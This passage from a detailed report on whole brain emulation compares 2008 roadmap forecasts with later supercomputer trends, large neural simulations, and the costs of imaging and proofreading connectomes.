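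Seung argued against inferring too much from the worm. Its 300 or so neurons fall into about a hundred types, so nearly every neuron needs its own model, and the cells are harder to record from than those of a mouse. The human brain has far fewer types of neuron than neurons, so if cells of one type behave alike, a modeller could build one model per type and reuse it billions of times. The worm would then be unusually hard to model for its size, and failure to model it would be weaker evidence about larger brains than Koch and Tononi supposed. Seung still expected cataloguing the human types to take many years.

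A more basic complaint was that nobody knew which unit of the brain to model. Jim Olds, a neuroscientist at George Mason University, told IEEE Spectrum that his field lacked a unifying theory. Markram took the neuron as the basic unit, but Olds asked what would follow if the unit were instead the ion channel, or the tiny spine on which a synapse sits. Participants in the roadmap's workshop had answered this question in an informal poll.

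The science writer John Horgan was more hostile to the subject. *Waiting for the Rapture*, the editorial in the 2008 issue of IEEE Spectrum that carried Koch and Tononi's article, introduced him as the writer of a book on how the mind resists explanation. In a 2009 essay, "Science Cult", which Scientific American later quoted, Horgan worried that smart people were taking "Kurzweil's sci-fi fantasies seriously". The quoted passage judges Kurzweil's followers and gives no estimate of how long brain research would take.

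Kenneth Miller, a theoretical neuroscientist at Columbia University, gave the longest estimate in a 2015 New York Times article. He saw no reason in principle why people could not one day reconstruct a working brain from its structure, but suggested that it might take "thousands or even millions of years". According to Slashdot's *Will You Ever Be Able To Upload Your Brain?*, he noted that the best connectome so far covered only a tiny piece of tissue, and thought that even a complete wiring diagram would be far from enough to reconstruct a mind.

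The rest of his argument was about what the diagram leaves out. In the passage reprinted in Hot Air's *Will you ever be able to upload your brain?* (2015), he explains that a dendrite, a branch where a neuron receives signals, responds according to its shape and molecular composition. Its parts adapt constantly to learn and to keep the brain stable. A connectome might give the average strength of a connection, but the actual strength varies over time. Chemicals from the brainstem and hormones from the body also change how the whole network behaves.

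The Brain Preservation Foundation, which promotes preserving brains so that people might later be revived, published a reply titled *Why Brain Emulation is Coming Sooner Than Many Think*. It compares emulation to a moon shot that would take decades of heavy spending. Its main scientific argument is that brains are noisy and highly redundant, so their function is unlikely to depend on individual molecules. It also argues that modellers can add hormones or changing synapses if they do matter.

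Adding a process to a model requires measuring it, and the reply barely covers how long that would take. It relies instead on the past exponential growth of computing, which the skeptics had not disputed. Miller's figure of thousands of years for the whole project is no better supported, since by his own account nobody had a realistic estimate of how long a brain-sized connectome would take.

### How the dated projects ended

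IBM reached its target for size early, in October 2012, when Modha's group ran a network with 1.37 × 10¹⁴ synapses on the Sequoia supercomputer. That number is close to common estimates for the human brain, but the network ran 1,542 times slower than real time. Modha (2012), in *10¹⁴*, wrote that the team had not built a "biologically realistic simulation of the complete human brain" and had simplified the neurons and synapses for engineering purposes. Synapse count is therefore a poor measure of progress towards emulation, since a network can have the right number without copying any connections from a person.

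Markram's deadline moved from 2019, the date he gave in Oxford, to 2023. In January 2013 the European Commission chose his Human Brain Project for one of two very large research grants. National Geographic's *Will We Ever… Simulate the Brain?* observed that he had been promising a simulated human brain within a decade "for years". Upworthy Science's *How the Human Brain Project Built a Mind of its Own* describes the project's goal as simulating the entire human brain by 2023, and reports that the project did not manage it.

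The official assessment barely discusses that goal. In *Human Brain Project 10 Years Assessment*, a review that the European Commission requested, Pipa, Chiappalone and colleagues (2024) give the project's specific objective as a computing infrastructure to help neuroscientists share, analyse and model data. By that measure, they judge the project a success. It involved more than 500 researchers and produced over 3,000 publications, a detailed atlas of the human brain, and EBRAINS, a platform that scientists at about 1,500 institutions had used by the time the project ended. It also produced software for modelling individual patients' brains, and doctors were testing it in a clinical trial on epilepsy.

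Scientific American's *Scientists Tried to Re-create an Entire Human Brain in a Computer* says that tools and infrastructure were a key aim from the launch, but the public had heard Markram promise a brain. The project ran into trouble in its first year under him, and he did not remain its director. It also received only €607 million, although the Commission had promised €1 billion. Scientific American puts the EU's share at €406 million, whereas Pipa and colleagues describe the whole sum as EU funding. The 40% shortfall could explain some delay, but it can't explain why the final review evaluates infrastructure rather than a brain.

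Markram continued to direct Blue Brain, which ran from 2005 to the end of 2024. Blue Brain Project's *Next Steps and Mission Accomplished* gives its final aim as a reference model of the whole mouse brain, built from data and from inference where data were missing. By "mission accomplished" the project meant that it had removed most of the obstacles to reconstructing model mouse brains semi-automatically. In its last year it released what Blue Brain Project's *News and Press Releases* calls the largest and most detailed models to date of regions of the rat's hippocampus and cortex. When it ended, five years after Markram's date for a human brain, the project was still working toward a model of the mouse brain, which has about a thousandth as many synapses.

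### Which disagreements were about dates

Markram and Modha gave the same year but disagreed about what counts as a simulated brain. Modha's claim was justified if a simulated brain is a network of the right size whose activity looks roughly natural, but not if it needs neurons with realistic branches and currents, regardless of how fast IBM's computer was.

Kurzweil's dates and the roadmap's also differed mainly because they referred to different things. On the roadmap's supercomputer trend, $1,000 would buy 10¹⁷ FLOPS in 2033, which agrees with Kurzweil's early 2030s, although on the commodity trend it would take until 2055. These dates treat one of Kurzweil's computations as one floating-point operation. The larger gap is in the computing power required, since a level 5 model needs 10²² FLOPS by the roadmap's printed figure and Kurzweil's requirement was 10¹⁶. His 2029 date also depends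 on how well a machine can converse, so an AI that draws little on neuroscience could prove it right without anyone having reverse-engineered a brain.

Markram, Koch and Tononi all worked on detailed biophysical models, but they disagreed about what to expect within the next few decades. Computing alone did not rule out Markram's date. On the roadmap's supercomputer trend, a machine able to run a level 5 human brain in real time would have cost about $125 billion in 2019, even with the roadmap's unit error corrected. But Markram had not promised real time, and a machine a thousand times slower would have cost about $125 million. He lacked the measurements needed to build the model, as Koch and Tononi had warned. The outcome supports them about 2019 and 2023, but it can't show whether the wait will last decades or, as Miller suggested, millennia.

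Miller and the Brain Preservation Foundation disagreed about the date because they disagreed about scale separation, meaning whether molecular detail averages out so that a modeller can ignore most of what Miller listed. The foundation's reply describes a way to test this, which Koch and a colleague, Michael Buice, proposed in a 2015 commentary on Blue Brain's rat model. Researchers would run the same experiments on the model and on living tissue, and the model would pass if an electrophysiologist got the same responses from both. This would give Blue Brain the criterion that Seung said it lacked, but only for electrical activity, so a model could pass without holding any of the animal's memories.

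## Whether computing has kept to the 2008 trend

The roadmap's dates were estimates of when computing would be sufficient for whole brain emulation. Since 2008, processing power per dollar has grown at about the rate of the roadmap's slower trend, the one for commodity computers. The price of memory has fallen far more slowly than Sandberg and Bostrom expected. Even so, several groups have simulated networks with as many neurons as a human brain by simplifying the neurons and making up the individual connections.

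### The fastest machines

The roadmap gave 2019 as the earliest year for a level 4 model, the spiking neural network, if supercomputers kept to their trend. In effect this was a date for the first exaflop computer (10¹⁸ FLOPS). Frontier, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, passed one exaflop in May 2022, three years late. Its speed was measured with Linpack, the test behind the Top500 list, in which a computer solves a large set of linear equations in 64-bit arithmetic. Modha had counted on the same growth for his near real-time simulation of the human cortex, so the computer he needed was also three years late.

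The delay has grown since then. IT-Online's *Chinese debutant is world's most powerful supercomputer* (2026) reports that LineShine, a machine in Shenzhen, took first place in June 2026 with 2.198 exaflops. On the roadmap's trend, the leading machine would have reached that speed in late 2020 and about 75 exaflops by June 2026, 34 times LineShine's score.

The roadmap's extrapolation for the five-hundredth fastest machine was even less accurate. It implies about 350 petaflops for June 2026, whereas TOP500's *Highlights* (2026) puts the entry level at 2.66 petaflops, about 130 times lower. A 350-petaflop computer would have been among the fastest in the world. According to Tom's Hardware's *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown* (2026), South Korea's Hanggang took twelfth place that November with 342.6 petaflops. Speed at the bottom of the list has grown tenfold every 7.3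 years since 2008, whereas the roadmap assumed tenfold growth every 3.92 years.

Part of the slowdown comes from AI companies buying the hardware. Only 27 new machines joined the Top500 in November 2026, the fewest since the list began in 1993, and ITPro's *The AI data center boom is sapping the strength of the Top500* (2026) attributes this to a shortage of memory and other components. Sandberg and Bostrom thought weak demand was the most likely thing to end the growth of computing. Demand is enormous, but most of it is for AI data centres, which seldom appear in the Top500. The AI boom can't explain the whole delay, because the first exaflop machine was already three years late when it arrived in 2022.

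### What a dollar buys

Affordability depends on price as well as speed. El Capitan, the American machine that LineShine displaced, scores 1.809 exaflops on Linpack. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, give $600 million as a typical cost for a leading supercomputer. Dividing one by the other gives about 3 gigaflops per dollar. For 2025, the roadmap's commodity formula gives 1.6 gigaflops per dollar and its supercomputer formula gives about 400. El Capitan therefore offers twice what the cautious trend predicted and less than a hundredth of what the optimistic one did. (These comparisons, and the recomputed dates below, are arithmetic on published figures, and the cost is only a round number.)

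El Capitan is about 1,760 times as fast as Roadrunner but cost about six times as much, so performance per dollar rose only 294-fold in 17 years, or tenfold every 6.9 years. The roadmap's formulas use dollars of about 2007, and prices have risen by roughly half since then. Adjusting for this inflation shortens the time for a tenfold improvement to about 6.4 years, the same as in the roadmap's commodity trend. The supercomputer trend failed because part of the growth in speed had come from higher spending, and because speed then grew more slowly.

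AI chips change the comparison because they do arithmetic with fewer digits. A 64-bit number holds about sixteen significant decimal digits and a 16-bit number about three, and a chip can process many more 16-bit numbers in the same time. Zanichelli and colleagues give a cluster of 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips a theoretical speed of over 100 exaflops at 16 bits, or about one petaflop per chip. Nvidia does not publish a price, but at the commonly reported figure of $30,000 per H100, a dollar buys about 33 gigaflops.

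A newer machine gives a similar result. Tom's Hardware's *AMD grabs over 40% of new TOP500 list for supercomputers* (2026) describes Lux, a US government computer with over 4,000 AMD chips. It reaches 317 petaflops at 64 bits, 20 exaflops at 8 bits and 40 exaflops at 4 bits. Lux is one of two machines in a $1 billion deal. If it accounts for half the money, a dollar buys 0.6 gigaflops at 64 bits and 40 at 8 bits.

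| Source of the figure | Precision | Gigaflops per dollar |
|---|---|---|
| Roadmap's commodity trend, 2025 | 64-bit | 1.6 |
| El Capitan, at $600 million | 64-bit | 3.0 |
| Nvidia H100, at $30,000, chip only | 16-bit | 33 |
| Lux, at $500 million | 8-bit | 40 |
| Roadmap's supercomputer trend, 2025 | 64-bit | 403 |

Even at low precision, the hardware falls about ten times short of the optimistic trend. The H100 figure also leaves out networking, buildings and cooling.

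AI companies have nonetheless built machines on a scale that the roadmap did not expect for decades. ITPro reports that the two largest data centres tracked by the research company Epoch AI together hold the equivalent of 2.12 million H100 chips. Their theoretical speed at 16 bits is about 2 × 10²¹ FLOPS, more than the 1.2 × 10²¹ that a level 5 model needs once the roadmap's unit error is corrected. At $30,000 each, that many H100s alone would cost about $64 billion.

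Power consumption is also a limit, as DeBenedictis warned in the 2004 study that the roadmap cites. El Capitan draws 29.69 megawatts, and at its efficiency the corrected level 5 model would need about 20 gigawatts, roughly the output of twenty large nuclear reactors. An H100 draws about 700 watts, so a machine built from H100s would need a little under one gigawatt before cooling. A level 5 emulation therefore looks practical only if low-precision arithmetic is good enough for neurons.

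### When low precision is acceptable

Because real brains are noisy, tracking a neuron's voltage to sixteen digits probably adds little to a model. Each synapse also seems to store little information. The roadmap's appendix cites estimates of 3 to 5 bits per synapse, so 8 bits are probably enough to record a connection's strength. Sandberg and Bostrom allowed only one byte for each variable in their level 5 memory estimate.

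Unlike noise, however, rounding errors can push a model in the same direction at every step. Suppose a program stores a neuron's voltage as a 16-bit number near −65 millivolts, where the values it can store are 0.0625 millivolts apart. A voltage drifting by 0.1 millivolts per millisecond should change by 0.01 millivolts in each time step of 0.1 milliseconds, but the computer rounds every such change to zero, so the stored voltage stays the same.

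Programmers can reduce rounding errors in low-precision arithmetic by storing the voltage as a difference from its resting value, since the representable numbers lie closer together near zero. They can also keep slowly changing quantities in 32 bits and do most of the other arithmetic in 16. Zanichelli and colleagues make a similar split in their estimates, assuming 16-bit operations but 32-bit state variables. Low precision is therefore likely to be safe for adding up thousands of noisy inputs, and riskier for slow processes such as the build-up of calcium in a cell. Nobody can yet confirm this on a whole brain, because the test would need a working emulation to compare with a low-precision copy.

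### Memory

The roadmap's estimate that $1 million would buy the 8,000 terabytes for a level 4 model in 2019 implies a price of $0.125 per gigabyte. Ordinary computer memory cost roughly $3 to $4 per gigabyte that year, so the same memory would have cost about $28 million. The trend price for 2026 is less than half a cent per gigabyte, far below what any seller charges, and the AI boom has made memory scarce.

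Large machines do have the capacity, at a much higher price. El Capitan has 5.4 petabytes of fast memory, about half of what the roadmap allowed for level 5. LineShine has more memory in total, about 13 petabytes across 22,680 nodes of 576 gigabytes each (Feng, Lyu and colleagues, 2026, *CerebroSim*), but only a ninth of it is fast.

Moving data in and out of memory has become a harder problem than storing it. The roadmap's records already showed memory capacity growing much faster than access speed, and Sandberg and Bostrom suggested that emulations might need many processors, each with its own memory. Zanichelli and colleagues cite estimates that peak processing speed triples every two years, while memory bandwidth grows 1.6-fold and the bandwidth of connections between chips 1.4-fold. Over ten years, these rates multiply processing speed by about 240, memory bandwidth by about 10 and connection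 bandwidth by about 5. Zanichelli and colleagues conclude that memory capacity and the links between chips have replaced raw processing power as the main hardware bottlenecks for models of mammalian brains.

Brain models are especially likely to run far below a computer's peak speed, because a neuron sends signals to thousands of targets scattered through memory, and each needs only a little arithmetic. Feng and colleagues' human-scale simulation on LineShine ran at 24.44 petaflops, about 1% of the 2.2-exaflop theoretical peak of the nodes it used. The roadmap's supercomputer trend is based on Linpack scores, which are a poor guide to how fast a brain model will run.

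Programmers can recover much of this loss with event-driven programs, which update a synapse only when a spike reaches it. The roadmap assumed that the computer updates every connection at every time step. Since most neurons are silent at any moment, Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the event-driven approach reduces the computing by a couple of orders of magnitude. The saving shrinks when neurons fire often, and it is harder to achieve for Hodgkin-Huxley neurons, whose currents change continuously. For simple neurons, the gain from event-driven programs and the loss from slow memory may roughly cancel out, so the roadmap's operation counts are a fair first guess.

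### The dates recomputed

The following dates start from El Capitan's 3 gigaflops per dollar and the H100's 33, treating both as 2025 figures, and assume that performance per dollar keeps improving tenfold every 6.9 years. Like the roadmap's dates, they are rounded down and cover only processing power.

| Model and budget | 2008 commodity trend | 2008 supercomputer trend | Recomputed, 64-bit | Recomputed, 16-bit |
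|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 4 (10¹⁸ FLOPS), $1 million | 2042 | 2026 | 2042 | 2035 |
| Level 5 as printed (10²² FLOPS), $1 million | 2068 | 2041 | 2069 | 2062 |
| Level 5 as printed, $1 billion | 2049 | 2030 | 2049 | 2042 |
| Level 5 corrected (1.2 × 10²¹ FLOPS), $1 million | 2062 | 2037 | 2063 | 2056 |
| Level 5 corrected, $1 billion | 2043 | 2026 | 2042 | 2035 |

The 64-bit dates are within a year of the 2008 commodity dates in every row. With low precision, each date is about seven years earlier. If the budgets are in 2007 dollars, as they were meant to be in the roadmap, the 64-bit dates for $1 million are two to four years earlier.

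With a budget of $1 billion, the roadmap's estimate of "before mid-century" therefore still holds, though only by a small margin if the printed requirement is right and the model needs 64-bit arithmetic. With $1 million, it fails for every version of level 5. The optimistic dates, which Muehlhauser and Salamon's readers relied on, have not held up.

The 16-bit dates could still be too late. If the speed of AI chips kept tripling every two years and their price did not rise, a tenfold improvement in speed per dollar would take 4.2 years, and the corrected level 5 model would cost $1 billion in 2031 and $1 million in 2044. Chip makers have charged more for each generation of their fastest chips, so these dates are close to a best case.

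Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) expect a human-scale model to need less computing than the roadmap's level 5. Their summary, *State of Brain Emulation 2025*, puts the requirement at about 10 exaflops and 1 to 3 petabytes of memory, and that for a mouse brain at 5 to 10 petaflops and 1 to 2 terabytes. Their full report considers models with simple spiking neurons and models with five-compartment neurons, whose synapses briefly change strength with use. The roadmap's level 5 neurons have 10,000 compartments each.

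Most of the apparent progress towards affordable human emulation comes from that smaller model. Zanichelli and colleagues acknowledge that realistic neurons might need hundreds of compartments or more, and that neither of their models includes the lasting changes in synapses that form new memories. They call the hardware requirement "radically uncertain" because nobody knows how much detail is necessary. In May 2026 the Allen Institute, a neuroscience research organisation where their co-author Anton Arkhipov is an investigator, said a human emulation would need roughly an entire dedicated data centre for its computing.

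### The largest simulations

Recent large simulations fall into two groups, one with realistic neurons and one with very many simple ones. Feng and colleagues summarise the earlier records along with their own:

| Simulation | Neurons | Synapses | Neuron model | Hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mouse cortex on Fugaku, 2025 | 9 million | 26 billion | Biophysical (level 5) | 145,728 nodes |
| Digital Brain, Fudan University, 2024 | 86 billion | 47.8 trillion | Point neurons (level 4) | 14,012 GPUs |
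| CerebroSim on LineShine, 2026 | 86 billion | 100 trillion | Point neurons (level 4) | 18,432 nodes |

The mouse simulation is the closest of the three to what Sandberg and Bostrom meant by level 5. It covers the cortex, which has about an eighth of a mouse's 70 million neurons, and it used most of Fugaku, a Japanese supercomputer that was the world's fastest until 2022. The simulation ran at an estimated 7.31 petaflops, less than 2% of Fugaku's Linpack score. The roadmap's supercomputer trend implied that by 2022, $100 million would buy enough computing to simulate a whole mouse brain at level 5 in real time.

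Speed is hard to compare across these runs. Feng and colleagues report that the main phase of CerebroSim took about 2,900 seconds of computing, but not how many seconds of brain activity it covered. Smaller models have clearer figures. In *Scalable Construction of Spiking Neural Networks using up to thousands of GPUs*, Golosio, Tiddia and colleagues (2025) simulated 32 areas of a macaque's visual cortex, with 4.13 million point neurons and 24.2 billion synapses. Their model ran about 15 times slower than real time on 32 graphics processors.

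An older run on Japan's K computer shows how much the hardware has improved. According to *Digital Twin Brain* (2023), it took 2,482 seconds on 82,944 nodes to simulate one second of a network with 1.86 billion neurons and 11.1 trillion synapses. Measured by synapses simulated per second of computing, Golosio's 32 processors were about a third as fast as the whole K computer. The comparison is rough, because the networks fired at different rates and a larger machine spends more of its time on communication.

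Press reports have also described a human-scale simulation on JUPITER, the German exaflop computer. Futurism's *Computer Brain* says that the team had shown its network could run there at a scale "effectively matching" the cerebral cortex, with 20 billion neurons and 100 trillion connections. This size is a projection in the paper by Golosio and colleagues. They ran their scaling test on up to 1,024 processors of Italy's Leonardo computer, with about 230 million neurons and 2.6 trillion synapses. For larger sizes, they measured memory use and construction time by having four processes build their own shares of the network without running it.

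### Why a network of human size is not an emulation

Size was never the main obstacle. IBM's 2012 network already had more synapses than CerebroSim, but CerebroSim adds some human anatomy. Feng and colleagues divided the brain into 19,968 blocks and estimated the number of neurons in each from a magnetic resonance scan. They took the probability of a connection between any two from a second kind of scan that traces bundles of nerve fibres.

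These scans contain far less information than the network requires. One number for each pair of blocks makes at most about 400 million numbers, or one for every 250,000 synapses. The program fills in the rest by choosing each synapse's target, strength and delay at random from statistical distributions. Different random numbers would produce a different network with the same statistics, which would work equally well for Feng and colleagues' purpose of studying disorders such as epilepsy. An emulation, however, would have to reproduce the particular connections, because they distinguish one person's brain from another's.

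CerebroSim also saves memory by a method that an emulation could not use. Instead of storing most of its synapses, the program regenerates a neuron's connections from the same random seed each time the neuron fires, so they are the same every time. In a test on part of the network, this and a more compact index cut memory use to 21.8% of the original. The method works because the connections are random and never change. A real person's synapses have individual strengths that no formula can regenerate, so a computer would have to store all 100 trillion.

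Zanichelli and colleagues set out minimum conditions for calling a model an emulation. It must include nearly all of the brain's neurons, represent the diversity of cell types, use at least point neurons, run on the timescale of individual spikes and be constrained by an accurate map of the synapses. CerebroSim meets the conditions on neuron number, neuron model and timescale, and it distinguishes some cell types. It fails the synapse map condition because nobody has mapped a human brain at that level. Feng and colleagues also left out learning because they judged the biological evidence insufficient to set its rules for a whole brain, so their network cannot form memories.

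## Whether a whole human brain can be scanned

Mapping a person's synapses would require scanning that person's brain, which is more than a litre of tissue. Sandberg and Bostrom estimated that 1,000 microscopes could image it in under four years, but they assumed machines a thousand times faster than those in use in 2008. Microscopes have since become much faster, and neuroscientists have mapped the entire brain of a fruit fly. For mammals, however, the largest cost turned out to be paying people to check the software's tracing of neurons, which the four-year estimate leaves out.

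### From tissue to images

After fixing a brain, technicians stain it with heavy metals such as osmium and embed it in plastic. The metal collects on cell membranes and scatters electrons, which makes the membranes visible. A diamond knife cuts the hardened tissue into sections tens of nanometres thick. A scanning electron microscope then sweeps a narrow beam across each section and records the electrons that bounce back from each spot.

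In 2008, handling the sections was difficult. Technicians usually scooped each one off a water surface by hand, with an eyelash. Some microscopes avoided this by imaging the face of the tissue block and then shaving off the imaged layer, but that destroyed each layer after one imaging. A Harvard group had built a prototype called ATLUM that kept the sections. It turned the tissue on a steel axle against a diamond knife, which peeled off one section per revolution, and a moving plastic tape collected the sections. Each section took about four minutes, and the most tissue the group had cut this way was a tenth of a cubic millimetre.

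Sandberg and Bostrom compared these methods on a block of 10 cubic millimetres, roughly what a study of one circuit in the visual cortex would need. At 5 by 5 by 50 nanometres per voxel, the block contains 8 × 10¹⁵ voxels. A microscope that images the face of a block reads about 100,000 voxels a second and would need more than 2,000 years. Sections on tape can take more stain, which gives a clear signal sooner, so a microscope can read about a million voxels a second and finish in roughly 250 years. With sections on tape, a researcher can also scan everything quickly at low resolution, then rescan only the neurons of interest, perhaps a thousandth of the volume, at full resolution. That takes only months. Emulating a whole brain requires every neuron, so far less of the volume can be skipped.

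### The roadmap's four years

Sandberg and Bostrom put a whole human brain at 1.1 × 10²¹ voxels of the same size. They assumed that only a tenth of these needed imaging at full resolution, because a microscope could cover bundles of long-distance fibres and the interiors of cell bodies more coarsely. To image that tenth they imagined 1,000 microscopes, each with 1,000 electron beams, and each beam reading a million voxels a second:

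1,000 × 1,000 × 10⁶ = 10¹² voxels per second

1.1 × 10²⁰ voxels ÷ 10¹² voxels per second = 1.1 × 10⁸ seconds, or about 3.5 years

Cutting the brain would take about as long as imaging it. At the prototype's pace, one machine needs about three months to cut 10 cubic millimetres and would need some 34,000 years to cut a human brain. Sandberg and Bostrom assumed 1,000 machines, each working ten times faster, which would take 3.5 years. The two stages would take seven years one after the other, but they could overlap if sections went to the microscopes as they were cut.

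The same chapter's conclusion gives 1.4 × 10²¹ voxels, which would add about a year of imaging. That count implies a brain of 1.75 litres, well above the 1 to 1.4 litres that Zanichelli and colleagues use, so the smaller voxel count is better.

Some of the inputs came from working machines. In 2008, a single beam read a million voxels a second from stained sections, and the Harvard images were sharp enough. But nobody had a microscope with a thousand beams or a cutting machine ten times faster than the prototype. The largest block the prototype had cut was about 14 million times smaller than a human brain. Nobody had shown, at that scale, how to choose the right tenth of the tissue for full-resolution imaging. Without that selection, the imaging would take 35 years.

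Sandberg and Bostrom offered the calculation "very tentatively". They based their ten-year forecast for the thousand-beam microscope on similar machines that the semiconductor industry was already developing to draw circuit patterns on chips. Converting one to scan tissue looked straightforward.

### Faster beams instead of more beams

No microscope with a thousand beams had appeared by 2018. The German manufacturer Zeiss had produced one with 61 beams by 2015, and Zanichelli and colleagues put the state of the art in 2025 at 91 beams. But each beam reads about 40 million voxels a second, much faster than Sandberg and Bostrom assumed. In short bursts, a 91-beam microscope reads up to 3.6 billion voxels a second, more than three times the rate they expected from a thousand beams.

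The average rate over months of work is far lower because the microscope stops for sample changes and maintenance. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate the effective rate at 100 to 200 million voxels a second, a tenth to a fifth of what the roadmap required. At that rate, 1,000 microscopes would take 17 to 35 years to image the chosen tenth of a human brain. Finishing in under four years would take 5,000 to 10,000 microscopes.

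Zanichelli and colleagues cite an even more demanding estimate, that imaging a human brain within a decade would take about 30,000 microscopes. That number is consistent with imaging all of the tissue at full resolution. They price an advanced microscope at $0.5 million to $10 million, so 30,000 would cost $15 billion to $300 billion, and maintenance over three to five years would cost about as much again. Only a handful of facilities in the world own several fast microscopes.

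The volume of data is another obstacle. The Allen Institute, which images mouse brain tissue with electron microscopes, considers a whole mouse brain a reasonable target but calls electron microscopy of a whole human brain impossible because of the data it would produce. It plans to trace human nerve fibres at lower resolution instead. A scan of a human brain at 10 nanometres per voxel side and two bytes per voxel would take up 2 to 2.8 zettabytes (a zettabyte is a billion terabytes), compared with an estimated 16 zettabytes of digital storage worldwide in 2025.

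Handling the data from a whole human brain scan is probably not impossible. Zanichelli and colleagues cite a compression method that shrinks such images 128-fold without harming the later tracing, which would leave about 20 exabytes, or 20 million terabytes. A one-year scan would produce about 600 terabits a second before compression, compared with the roughly 400 terabits a second that the detectors at CERN's particle collider already pass on after filtering. Zanichelli and colleagues conclude that the data would be manageable if the images were compressed and processed in a data centre next to the microscopes. The scan would still be expensive. Payne (2024) estimates in *A roadmap to scale connectomics to entire mammalian brains* that keeping the raw images of a single mouse brain in cloud storage would cost more than $1 billion.

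### The largest maps so far

Neuroscientists have completed maps of whole brains only for small animals. By Schons's count in 2026, ten roundworms and two fruit flies had complete wiring diagrams. For mammals, the best maps cover about a cubic millimetre, and people have checked only a small part of each:

| Tissue | Year | Volume | Neurons | Synapses | Human checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult fruit fly, whole brain | 2024 | 0.04 mm³ | 140,000 | 50 million | Whole brain, 33 person-years |
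| Human temporal cortex | 2024 | 1 mm³ | 16,000 | 150 million | 104 neurons, over 3.5 hours each |
| Mouse visual cortex | 2025 | 1 mm³ | 120,000 | 523 million | About 1,700 neurons, up to 40 hours or more each |

Software first traced the fly's neurons and made millions of errors. According to *First map of every neuron in an adult fly brain*, an announcement from UKRI, Britain's public research funder, 287 researchers in more than 76 laboratories corrected the errors with help from volunteers. Their 33 person-years of work come to about 28 minutes per neuron, assuming 2,000 working hours a year. Schons gives 20 to 30 minutes for a fly neuron.

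Other researchers have since mapped a male fly's brain and nerve cord. They cut the tissue into 66 pieces, then repeatedly imaged each piece's surface and shaved it off. UKRI's *World-first map of a male fly brain a win for neuroscience* reports that seven microscopes ran for a year to produce the images. A mouse brain has about 10,000 times the volume of a fly's, so the same microscopes would need thousands of years to image one. Sandberg and Bostrom had ruled out this method for large volumes for the same reason.

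The mouse tissue, about 0.2% of a mouse's brain, came from a programme called MICrONS. Lab Manager reports that scientists at Baylor College of Medicine recorded the neurons' activity while the mouse watched films, then colleagues at the Allen Institute took over the tissue. If each of the 1,700 checked neurons took 40 hours, checking them took 34 person-years, about the same as for the entire fly.

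The human fragment is less than a millionth of a brain. It has about an eighth as many neurons per unit volume as the mouse sample, because human neurons are larger and more widely spaced. For the same reason, a human brain has about 2,400 times the volume of a mouse brain but only about 1,200 times as many neurons.

Larger mammalian maps were still under way when Schons wrote in 2026. Researchers in a programme that the US National Institutes of Health launched in 2023 aim to scan about a thirtieth of a mouse brain by 2028 and to build the infrastructure for a complete mouse map by 2033. Groups at Harvard, the Janelia research campus and Google had imaged the whole brain of a larval zebrafish, which has about 100,000 neurons. They expected to finish its wiring diagram in 2026, after seven years and more than $10 million.

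### Why checking costs more than imaging

In 2023 the Wellcome Trust estimated that imaging a whole mouse brain would cost $200 million to $300 million, and that proofreading, which means correcting the software's tracing, would cost $7 billion to $21 billion. According to Schons, the imaging would take 20 electron microscopes about five years and produce about 500 petabytes of data, and the whole project could take up to 17 years. Payne's version of the budget adds about $800 million for aligning the images and tracing them automatically. Payne puts proofreading at more than 95% of the total, which is right only at the top of the range, since at $7 billion it is about 86%.

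Tracing software can break one neuron into several fragments or join two neurons into one, and either mistake can assign thousands of synapses to the wrong cell. Such mistakes are almost inevitable in long, thin axons, because an axon one millimetre long crosses 50,000 sections, each 20 nanometres thick. If the software picks the right outline in 99.99% of sections, its chance of following the whole millimetre without an error is 0.9999⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.7%. For an even chance, it could make no more than one error in about 72,000 sections.

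Zanichelli and colleagues name damaged or missing sections as a leading cause of errors that people have to fix. Imaging can run day and night and takes no more judgement for difficult tissue than for easy tissue, but a proofreader has to follow the branches of each neuron and decide where a broken one continues. Mouse neurons are bigger than fly neurons and have more complicated branches, so proofreading one can take 40 hours or more, compared with half an hour for a fly neuron.

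Wellcome's *Scaling up connectomics* estimates that the checking for a mouse brain would take about 100,000 person-years with the technology of the time. That is just under three hours for each of the 70 million neurons, and the $7 billion to $21 billion cost works out to $70,000 to $210,000 per person-year. If every neuron took 40 hours, the checking would take 1.4 million person-years. Zanichelli and colleagues price those 40 hours at about $400, with outsourced workers at $10 an hour, so checking a whole mouse brain would cost $28 billion. But the 40-hour figure is for some of the hardest neurons in the cortex, so the true average is probably lower.

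The imaging estimate may also be too low. Zanichelli and colleagues put the running cost of an advanced microscope at $1,000 to $5,000 an hour, while Wellcome's figures imply only $230 to $340. At the higher rates, imaging a mouse brain would cost between $0.9 billion and $4.4 billion, which is still less than the cost of checking.

### Better tracing software

Connectomics, the mapping of these wiring diagrams, became much cheaper for small animals as software took over the tracing. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the original roundworm map cost $16,500 per neuron in today's money, and that recent work on larval zebrafish costs about $100 per neuron. Mammals remain expensive. Schons puts the cost of proofreading alone at about $1,000 per neuron in rodents. Mapping a whole mouse brain for $1 billion would require a total cost of around $10 per neuron, and mapping a human brain for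 the same price would require about one cent per neuron.

The largest reported improvement is PATHFINDER, which Google Research released in 2025. The program first assembles many candidate neurons from the fragments. A second model, trained on thousands of neurons that people had checked, then scores how realistic each candidate's branches and curves are, and the program rejects the implausible candidates. Its developers report an 84-fold increase in proofreading speed. Schons gives the new speed as 67,200 cubic micrometres of tissue an hour.

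If that means an hour of a person's time, checking a mouse brain of 500 cubic millimetres would take about 3,700 person-years instead of 100,000. At Wellcome's implied cost of labour, the work would cost $260 million to $780 million, about the same as the imaging. In 2008, a person tracing membranes by hand took one to two hours to cover one cubic micrometre.

This result comes from the developers' own preprint and from one kind of high-quality image. Zanichelli and colleagues caution that it still needs validation on other data. Brown, Farkas and colleagues (2026), in *ConnectomeBench2*, still call proofreading the step that limits the speed of the process. They released more than 716,000 decisions by expert proofreaders on mouse, human, zebrafish and fly tissue so that others can train programs to correct split and merged neurons. Each neuron a person checks adds training data, so the cost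 should keep falling as the maps grow.

### Swelling the tissue and labelling the neurons

Expansion microscopy could avoid the need for electron microscopes. Light microscopes can't separate details closer together than about 250 nanometres. In 2015 Chen and colleagues got around this limit by embedding tissue in a gel that enlarges it as the gel swells in water. Researchers can now expand brain tissue 20-fold or more, enough for an ordinary light microscope to show synapses.

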